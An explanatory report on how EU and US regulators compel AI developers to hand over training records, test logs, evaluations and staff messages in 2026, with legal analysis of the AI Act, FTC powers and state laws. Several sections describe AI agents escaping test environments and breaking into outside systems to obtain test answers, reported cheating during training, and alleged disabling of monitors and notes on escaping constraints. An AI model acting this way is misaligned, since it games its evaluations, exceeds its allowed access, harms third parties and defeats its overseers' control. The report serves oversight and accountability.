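# Compelling AI developers to hand over training records and internal evaluations

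## What records regulators want and what makes a demand compulsory

A compulsory demand is an official order to produce records or answer questions that can be enforced by a penalty or a court. Tax, competition and financial authorities have sent such orders to companies for generations. In 2026, regulators and prosecutors in the United States and the European Union sent a series of them to developers of large AI models, mainly OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The demands became more frequent after July, when both companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

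Most of the law involved is older than the technology. American states have relied largely on consumer-protection statutes. The European Union has a newer law, the AI Act, which has rules for general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of these models and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

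### Four kinds of record

Anyone can question a released model, and a well-funded regulator can do so on a large scale. The answers show how the model behaves today with the developer's filters in place, but most legal questions are about what the developer did in the past, what it knew at the time, and whether its public statements were consistent with both.

Training records are the data a model learned from, plus the documents and logs that show where the data came from and how the training went. They could prove that a developer copied books or took in personal data without permission, or that a fault first appeared halfway through training and the developer did not investigate. Prompting the finished model is a poor substitute because the model consists of billions of numbers and contains no list of its sources. A tester can sometimes get it to reproduce a passage word for word, which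 is good evidence that the passage was in the data, but a failure to reproduce it shows very little. Prompting also cannot establish whether the developer had a licence to use the passage.

Model logs are the stored records of what a model did, including its conversations with users and its actions during tests. They matter most when people disagree about a particular event. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI after two shootings in which, according to press accounts, the suspects had asked ChatGPT questions while planning. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly urged the individuals to seek real-world support (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The logs would show what ChatGPT answered, but asking it the same questions now would not, because its output varies between runs and the company may have changed the model since. Test logs also record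 specific events. Fortune (2026) describes an evaluation run as a single session in which a model gets a task in a controlled environment and the developer logs its actions for review.

An internal evaluation is a test that a developer runs on its own model to measure its abilities, its faults or the strength of its safeguards. When testers try to make the model do harm or break its rules, the test is called red-teaming. Reports of such tests could prove that a developer knew of a danger before release, or that it advertised a safeguard its own staff had already beaten. Outsiders cannot recreate these tests, partly because developers often run them with the protections off. OpenAI (2026) estimates the most its models could do as hackers by testing them without the filters it puts on its products. Some of the tested models are never released to the public. Even a perfect repeat of a test would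 show only what the model can do, not what the developer knew when it decided to release the model.

Regulators also ask for staff messages about safety, such as emails, chat threads, memos and meeting notes. These are evidence of what people knew and why they acted, including who warned whom and what the recipient did next. Experiments on a model can't provide that evidence. In the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the state told OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and to hand over the documents about those concerns.

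### What makes a demand compulsory

When disclosure is voluntary, the developer chooses what to disclose and when. After the July break-in, outsiders wanted to know how OpenAI's agents had reasoned about what they were doing. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report once its review was complete but had given no timeline, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI published the report with a long summary on 26 August, but the company decided what to include. The commitments on internal oversight and independent auditing that OpenAI and other developers made to the White House are also voluntary. Duball calls that framework nonbinding in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident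 notices*.

An official letter is not automatically compulsory. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues from other states asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve eleven categories of material and to stop certain hacking tests. Their letter warned that failing to preserve the material could bring sanctions if a lawsuit followed. That is a real threat, but the letter did not require OpenAI to hand over any records.

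A standing duty to report applies continuously to every developer it covers, and the rule fixes in advance what they must report. In October, the US government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced a mandate of this kind, which requires the whole industry to report incidents immediately and remedy them. A compulsory demand goes to a named company, and the official who drafts it chooses the questions, so it can cover things that nobody thought to put in a reporting rule.

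Private litigants can also get documents from a developer through what American lawyers call discovery, but they have to file a claim first, and they get only documents relevant to it. A regulator can demand documents before it has accused anyone of wrongdoing, often to find out whether an accusation is warranted.

In a search, officers arrive with a warrant and take the records themselves, whereas a demand leaves the company's staff to find and sort them. The company's lawyers can object to a demand before the company hands anything over, and most of the legal argument over demands takes place at that stage.

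Compulsory demands for records have different names in different places. In the United States, a court, a grand jury (a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges), a prosecutor or an agency may issue a subpoena, which is an order to produce documents or testify. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection and competition agency, has its own form, the civil investigative demand, which it uses before any lawsuit. Journalists usually call this a subpoena too. The European Commission sends a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, and can fine a developer that does not answer.

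### The incidents of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. The agents had been taking internal tests of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet. They escaped it and entered Hugging Face's systems to find the test answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company discovered the incident on 19 July, when a security alert prompted an investigation, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

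The main cause of the incident was a research model that OpenAI had built for internal use only. The company has since deactivated and encrypted it. A regulator with a ChatGPT account therefore could not have tested the model before or after the incident.

OpenAI's account also shows why authorities want more than one kind of record. The company reviewed its training records and found that complex forms of cheating had become more frequent during a run that contributed to this model, which dates the trouble to well before the break-in. It also acknowledged that an internal team had seen early signs in late May, and that the people who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp their significance. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how that happened. Relying on press reports, the attorneys general who wrote in August also alleged that someone had disconnected monitoring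 systems in earlier tests and that one agent had left notes on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Staff messages from May to July are the obvious place to check all this.

The problem extended beyond Hugging Face. Duball reported that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic disclosed the results on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, making up three incidents, Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. The incidents involved three models, one of them an unreleased research model. Anthropic attributed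 them mostly to operational failure, not to any aim of the models' own.

Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it had not yet managed to reach the third. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, so a member of the public using Claude would not have found it either. The logs were the only evidence anyone had, and for about three months nobody had checked them for this behaviour. They also contain details that affect how serious the incidents look. In four runs, the older of the two released models concluded that its target was real and kept attacking it, whereas the research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. All of this is Anthropic's reading of its own transcripts. It was arranging for METR, an independent evaluator, to see the full set, which would be a useful check but depends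 on Anthropic's consent.

### The demands made in 2026

Authorities had begun sending demands to OpenAI before any of this came out. The main ones of the year run as follows.

- **April.** Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, by the dating in Particle.news' *Coalition of State Attorneys General Subpoenas OpenAI*; its prosecutors have used subpoenas too.
- **12 June.** New York's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI for a coalition of states, 42 of them according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. The subjects ran from advertising and health data to deep learning models and internal company policies, a source told the news agency for Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026).
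- **August.** The European Commission used its AI Act powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had this from the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, who did not say which companies.
- **24 August.** The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.
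- **30 September.** California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, which its attorney general made public the next day, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.
- **By 9 October.** The Commission sent requests for information about the incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.
- **14 October.** The FTC sent civil investigative demands to both companies, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, lists security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies among the subjects.

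The June subpoena was mostly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Next Web (2026) reported that the states also wanted OpenAI's internal policies on safety tests before a release, but this was one item in a long list. From August on, the tests themselves were a main subject, along with models that no customer had ever used. The October requests from Brussels show the change most clearly. The AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

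The scope of the demands is harder to judge because few of them are public. Alabama published its subpoena in full. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the two federal demands, but their contents are known only from the unnamed person who described them to Curi. The same person said the agency would send further demands to third-party AI organisations and planned to make top executives testify.

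California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in less than seven weeks after the subpoena, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported on 16 November. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models were being tested at the time.

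The demands raise three questions, and that doubt belongs to the first, which is what an authority may demand, from whom, and how much at once. The second is whether a developer may withhold records because they would incriminate someone, because a lawyer commissioned them, because rivals would profit from them, or because the demand violates free speech. The third is how the demands affect testing. Anthropic found its three incidents because it had kept 141,006 transcripts and chose to read them, and a developer that expects a prosecutor to read its transcripts might keep fewer.

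## Powers to demand records in the European Union and elsewhere

The AI Act requires developers to write certain documents whether or not anyone asks for them, so the European Commission can request some files by name. The Commission can also demand further information, test the model, and fine a company that refuses or misleads it. These rules cover any developer (a "provider" in the Act) that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

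### What developers must write down

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models of every size. Each must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. An annex to the Act lists the contents, which include the model's design, the training method, the origin of the training data and the computing power used. The documentation must also cover how the provider tested the model and what the tests found. The provider also needs a policy for obeying EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's guidance, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements, but their developers must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

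Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate such a model, red-team it and document the red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The model's technical documentation must describe the evaluations and their results in detail.

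Developers must write a description, but neither article obliges them to keep every test transcript or the emails in which staff argued about the results. An official who read only the compulsory file on a Claude model would probably learn which kinds of hacking tests Anthropic ran and how the model scored. The file need not contain any of the 141,006 transcripts that Anthropic searched for incidents, so the Commission has to ask to see them.

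### The request for information

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it may also ask for any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This broader power covers test transcripts, model logs and staff messages, and is mainly limited by the requirement that the information be necessary.

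A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn the company of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to send a request.

The Commission's power under Article 91 is narrower in some respects than its American counterparts. It applies only to the provider, so the Commission cannot use it against an outside evaluator, a cloud company or a former employee. The provider answers through the people who legally represent it or through its lawyers, and its engineers do not have to testify under oath. Article 91 also does not let officials enter the provider's offices. The threat of a fine for an incomplete answer is the main check on how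 well the provider searches its own files.

### Access to the model itself

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) or other means, including the source code.

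The Act left the practical details to a later regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

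The access that the Regulation lists extends well beyond an API to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), source code and hosting infrastructure. Evaluators may also inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model, so they can study its internal workings as well as its answers. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, who can often use versions of the model without the safeguards applied to customers.

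The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and the deadline, and may set minimum speeds and capacities. Without these minimums, a company could formally comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

Under Article 2(3) of the Regulation, the Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access during its own tests, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the evaluators' questions, learn what they suspected, and adjust the model before the next round. But without logs, the provider would have no record of its own if it wanted to dispute the results, and Article 2 does not oblige the Commission to keep one instead.

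Outside experts will probably do much of this work, because the enforcing unit had only 36 people when the powers began, according to The Next Web. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider ownership, management and staff shared with the provider, and any contracts between the two over at least the previous twelve months. This could be awkward, because many of the evaluators who know frontier models best learned about them by working with the developers. The Regulation does not ban these evaluators outright, but a provider may object to an appointment. Experts must keep what they see confidential.

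### Fines and other measures

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is the same for failing to comply with a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to the model as it is for breaching the safety duties. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

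According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a second request to a company that ignored the first, and fines it only if it ignores the second too. Article 101 does not require a second request, so Euractiv is probably describing how the Commission intends to proceed.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of no more than 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, and each request for information restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years from the conduct. If the Commission sent a request in October 2026 about conduct in July 2026, it could impose a fine until October 2031, and later requests could extend that to July 2036.

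Some lawyers think these powers are too weak. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market and that fines were the strongest measure it could take. The legal texts contradict the first claim. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The July Regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, where there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission has found a prima facie breach. It is harder to answer Scannell's practical worry that a ban may achieve little if people can still get the model online.

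### The requests of August and October 2026

Press reports date the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic differently. There were probably two rounds.

The Commission certainly sent a round of questions in the week of 26 August. According to Euractiv, it asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use of a model after release. At the same time, it sent questions about copyright to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

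Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. OpenAI and Anthropic could have been among those it left out.

On 9 October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) carried the interview and reported that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests, but it does not establish when the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were sent. The subjects Virkkunen listed in a speech five days later (security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use) closely match the August questions. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the speech and adds that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Both companies were therefore probably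 in the August round.

The best evidence for a separate October round came two months later. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by Stanciuc, said the Commission wrote to both companies in October to ask for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU. Those questions do not appear in the descriptions of the August round.

The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and had not found that either company broke the law. Under the July Regulation, it may use its investigative powers, including evaluating a model, before it opens formal proceedings.

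### Whether the Act reaches internal tests

The incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts some research and testing, so it may not cover them. This question now affects more than two developers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that Google had disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

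Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service, but does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, to a customer or for the company's own use in the EU.

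The argument for exemption starts from the wording of Article 2(8), which covers testing before release. OpenAI was testing models that it had not released. Scannell told Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny, that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell also thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Küsters similarly concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) probably puts the break-in outside the Act's incident-reporting rules.

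Other parts of the Act support this reading. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its scope provision mentions only placing such models on the market, whereas for AI systems it also mentions putting them into service. On a strict reading, a model that never leaves the company falls outside the Act. A fine also needs a clear legal basis, and Scannell's point that the drafters never envisaged escapes during testing counts against stretching the text to cover them.

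The most detailed argument for coverage comes from Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Pistillo wrote it before the incidents and set out objections as well as arguments. It runs as follows:

1. A model on its own can do little. To make it useful to staff, a developer builds it into a system with tools, files and permissions.
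2. When staff in the Union start to use that system, the developer has put it into service, because the definition includes the company's own use.
3. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service.
4. Article 2(8) covers only the time before that point, so the exemption has ended.

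Article 2(6) would then exempt the company only if scientific research were the model's sole purpose. The Act does not define scientific research but contrasts it with product-oriented research, and Pistillo turns to the EU's chemicals law, which draws a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research means work under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, a small model that a laboratory trains to study deception would count as scientific, and training methods that improve a commercial model would not. Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is used for scientific research on an enormous scale, and the meaning of research in EU data-protection law is broad enough to include privately funded technological development.

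This argument is weakest on geography, because the definition refers to own use in the Union. A model that OpenAI's staff used in California might not qualify unless staff in Europe also used it or its output. Recital 97 also makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could rely on that exception, although a break-in at another company would make it hard to show that people's rights were unaffected. Courts also use recitals only to interpret a law's articles, not to override them.

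The Commission has adopted part of this argument. It told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. A Commission official also gave Euronews a simpler theory, quoted by Bot Mutiny, under which the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase but can enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

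The comparison explains why escapes should be regulated, but it does not fit the Act's text well. The Act's duties begin when a provider releases a model or puts it to use, and an escape is neither. The exception for real-world testing does not help much either, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to reach Hugging Face.

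The Commission would do better to rely on the models that these companies already sell in Europe. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and reduce the systemic risks of those models. The code of practice that the Commission uses to spell out this duty applies it to a model's whole life, including development before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested this approach when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would suit the Anthropic case best, since two of the three Claude models involved are now on the market, and is less promising for OpenAI's internal research model. Pistillo's argument applies if OpenAI's staff were already using that model for ordinary work in Europe when it was tested, but the exemption probably holds if the model existed only to be studied.

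OpenAI's conduct is some evidence that the matter is not clear-cut. According to Euractiv, it notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, although a cautious company might do that without conceding that the Act applied. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment did not give companies enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need an update if the exemption is so broad.

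The dispute matters more for fines than for access to records. OpenAI and Anthropic both have general-purpose models on the EU market, so Article 91 applies to them whatever the status of a particular research model. The Commission can ask for test records it needs to judge the released models. It can also reasonably ask who used an unreleased model, where and for what, because it needs those facts to tell whether the exemption applies. A company could still object that records of a purely experimental model are not necessary for that purpose. No EU court has yet ruled on the point.

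### Companies and files outside the Union

Most of the developers concerned are based in the United States or China, as are most of their servers. To reach them, Article 54 of the Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release and answers to the AI Office. Article 91 requires the provider "or its representative" to supply information, so the Commission can address a request to someone in the Union. The company then has to retrieve the files, wherever it stores them, and send them electronically.

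Courts in the member states will enforce a fine against a company's European assets, but American courts have traditionally refused to collect penalties for foreign governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have many European customers, and the risk to that business is probably enough to make them answer a demand for records.

Chinese developers are harder to compel. Many release models that anyone can download, and they may have little property in Europe to seize. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese government's approval. If that rule covers the AI Office, as seems likely, the Chinese firms that received binding requests need Beijing's permission to comply in full.

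### Britain, South Korea and China

Britain relies on older laws and on agreements with developers. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release with the developers' consent, but has no statutory power to demand them. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the data-protection regulator can order a company to supply information and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover if it fails to comply. That ceiling is higher than the AI Act's, but the power extends only to matters involving personal data. It would cover chat logs and scraped personal information, but not most records of a hacking test.

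South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect on 22 January 2026. The science ministry can demand materials from a company that it suspects of breaking certain duties. It can also send officials to inspect documents on the company's premises, which Articles 91 and 92 of the European law do not allow. Large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

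China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require providers to cooperate with inspections. On demand, a provider must explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its rules for labeling the data, and how its algorithms work. The Measures are more specific about training data than Article 91. But they do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover unreleased research models either.

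## Powers to demand records in the United States

The United States has no national counterpart to the AI Act, so its officials demand AI records mostly under consumer-protection laws that apply to nearly every business. These laws have no general exemption for research, and a regulator can ask about a failed internal test without showing that the developer has released the model. But the regulator usually has to connect the demand to a possible deception or unfair practice, and some important questions about AI safety have no obvious connection to either.

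### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive and unfair practices. A company deceives consumers when it makes a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair when it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that exceeds any benefit to consumers or competition. Most states have similar statutes, which their attorneys general enforce.

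The FTC can use test records most easily in a deception case. Suppose a developer advertises that its model will not help criminals write malware, although its red team got the model to do so a month earlier. The red-team report would show that the developer had reason to know the claim was false. This is probably why the FTC's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as security incidents. It also means the FTC has less to investigate when a developer makes few claims about its model.

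An unfairness claim suits the July incidents better than a deception claim, because no advertisement misled Hugging Face. Two appeals court decisions would help the FTC. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the court held that a website had acted unfairly by letting fraudsters create cheques on strangers' bank accounts, even though the victims had never used the site. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), another court let the FTC treat a hotel chain's weak computer security as an unfair practice. Both are imperfect precedents, because neither company's own software had broken into anything. The FTC would also have to show substantial injury to consumers, which would be difficult if the agents took only a set of test answers.

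The FTC can demand records without proving any of this, as long as it shows that they are relevant to a possible violation. Consumer protection is an awkward basis for asking whether an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the leading developers publish policies about such dangers, and the FTC can ask whether they followed them.

### The civil investigative demand

A civil investigative demand can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. Unlike a request under Article 91, it can go to anyone who may have relevant material, not only to the developer. The procedure has five main steps:

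1. The FTC's commissioners adopt a resolution that authorises compulsory demands on a subject. In November 2023 they adopted one for AI products and services that lasts ten years.
2. A commissioner signs the demand and the agency serves it. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and cite the law that the conduct may have broken.
3. The company's lawyers meet FTC staff, normally within 14 days, to discuss any objections. The staff can extend deadlines or drop some of the questions.
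4. The company may petition the commissioners to limit or quash (cancel) the demand, normally within 20 days of service. While they consider the petition, the company does not have to comply with the parts it has challenged.
5. If the company loses and still refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. A company that disobeys the court's order can be in contempt, which may bring heavy fines or even jail for the people responsible.

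The fourth step gives companies a reason to negotiate. The commissioners rule on their own agency's demand, so petitions often fail, and the FTC publishes both the petition and the ruling. A company that objects may therefore reveal an undisclosed investigation. Disclosure matters less to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the FTC has already confirmed that it is investigating them.

Unlike the European Commission under the AI Act, the FTC cannot fine a company for refusing a civil investigative demand. It has to go to court, so a determined company can delay for months. However, destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a serious crime, and people who do it can go to prison.

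### The demands of October 2026

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026 and acknowledged it about two weeks before the October demands became public, according to CBS News. The inquiry also covers METR, according to the headline *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

The FTC has not published the October demands, which are each more than 50 pages long. An earlier demand to OpenAI, published by the Washington Post in July 2023, gives some idea of the format. In that 20-page document, the FTC asked how OpenAI obtained its training data, how it assessed models before release, and what it did when ChatGPT made false statements about real people. The FTC could present all of these as consumer-protection questions, but the answers would also interest AI safety researchers.

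On 26 October the agency moved on to demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Executives can explain decisions that nobody wrote down, such as why a company ran a test with reduced safeguards or who accepted the risk. They testify under oath and may bring a lawyer.

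Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that same day, ahead of one of the largest stock-market listings in history. Its prospectus had warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demands appeared to confirm this. Whether the scrutiny was disproportionate is hard to judge, because the spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify but did not name them. Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

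The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force and has said that companies should not release unsafe AI systems, according to Curi. But Section 5 does not let the FTC approve models before release. If the investigation finds a danger that involves no deception or unfair practice, the agency would need another law to act on it.

### Section 6(b) orders

The FTC's other main tool is Section 6(b) of the same Act, which lets the agency order companies to file special reports about their business, conduct and management. The FTC uses these orders to study an industry and need not suspect anyone of deception or unfairness.

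In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent 6(b) orders about companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists the recipients as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they made money from users' attention, developed and approved characters, and used personal information from conversations. It also asked how they tested for harm before and after release, which covers internal evaluations. The commissioners voted 3–0 to approve the orders and gave no date for finishing the study.

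The FTC may have chosen only seven recipients because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get White House approval before it puts identical questions to ten or more companies. The FTC often writes to fewer than ten for this reason.

A company can petition to quash a 6(b) order, much as it can with a civil investigative demand, and the government can ask a court to enforce the order. The penalty for filing late is only about $700 a day. The FTC may also open an enforcement investigation if a company's answers to the study reveal a possible violation.

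The FTC could use similar orders to ask developers how they isolate their hacking tests and how long they keep the transcripts. It would not have to connect every question to an advertisement or an injured consumer. The 2026 civil investigative demands are better suited to building a case against a particular company.

### State subpoenas

State attorneys general can use their own powers without the FTC's permission. New York's attorney general can subpoena a company when investigating deceptive practices, or repeated fraud or illegality in business. A recent amendment extended the state's consumer law to unfair and abusive practices.

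New York's attorney general used these powers for the June subpoena to OpenAI. The subjects included user engagement and retention and the treatment of minors and older people, a source told Méndez and Seetharaman of Reuters. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively. In a joint investigation like this one, each state keeps its own legal authority, but the offices usually divide the work and share documents. This saves the company from answering dozens of separate subpoenas, although dozens of states may still sue it.

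Four months later, on the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Curi, they alleged that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. It is unclear whether they used documents from the June subpoena.

In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and he served the subpoena at the end of the month. California law lets the attorney general demand records and testimony before filing a lawsuit, and ask a state court to compel a company that refuses. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers more than the federal one because it prohibits any "unlawful" business practice, including one that violates another statute. If OpenAI's conduct broke a computer-crime law, for example, the state could treat the violation as unfair competition too.

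The investigation explicitly covers internal tests. Duball quotes Bonta as saying that developers must prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing and development as well as after release. It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act imposes that duty before release, but California's consumer laws don't distinguish between testing and release. OpenAI can still argue that testing a model it never sold is not a business practice that affects consumers.

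### What California and New York require developers to report

California and New York have also passed laws that place standing duties to report on the largest developers.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That is ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must do the following:

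- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

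Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in the published documents, but they must keep the blacked-out material for five years. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The emergency office can pass incident reports to other state agencies and the federal government. Only the attorney general can sue for violations, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

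When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. The main change was to let the state punish a developer for breaking its own published rules. Consumer-protection investigators can also compare a published framework with what the developer's staff did.

The law does not require a company to keep every test transcript or hand over its complete internal evaluations. It also defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would qualify only under a provision about models that deceive their developers to get round controls. That provision requires evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer could easily dispute. California therefore needed its subpoena to learn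 much about the largest known escape of the year.

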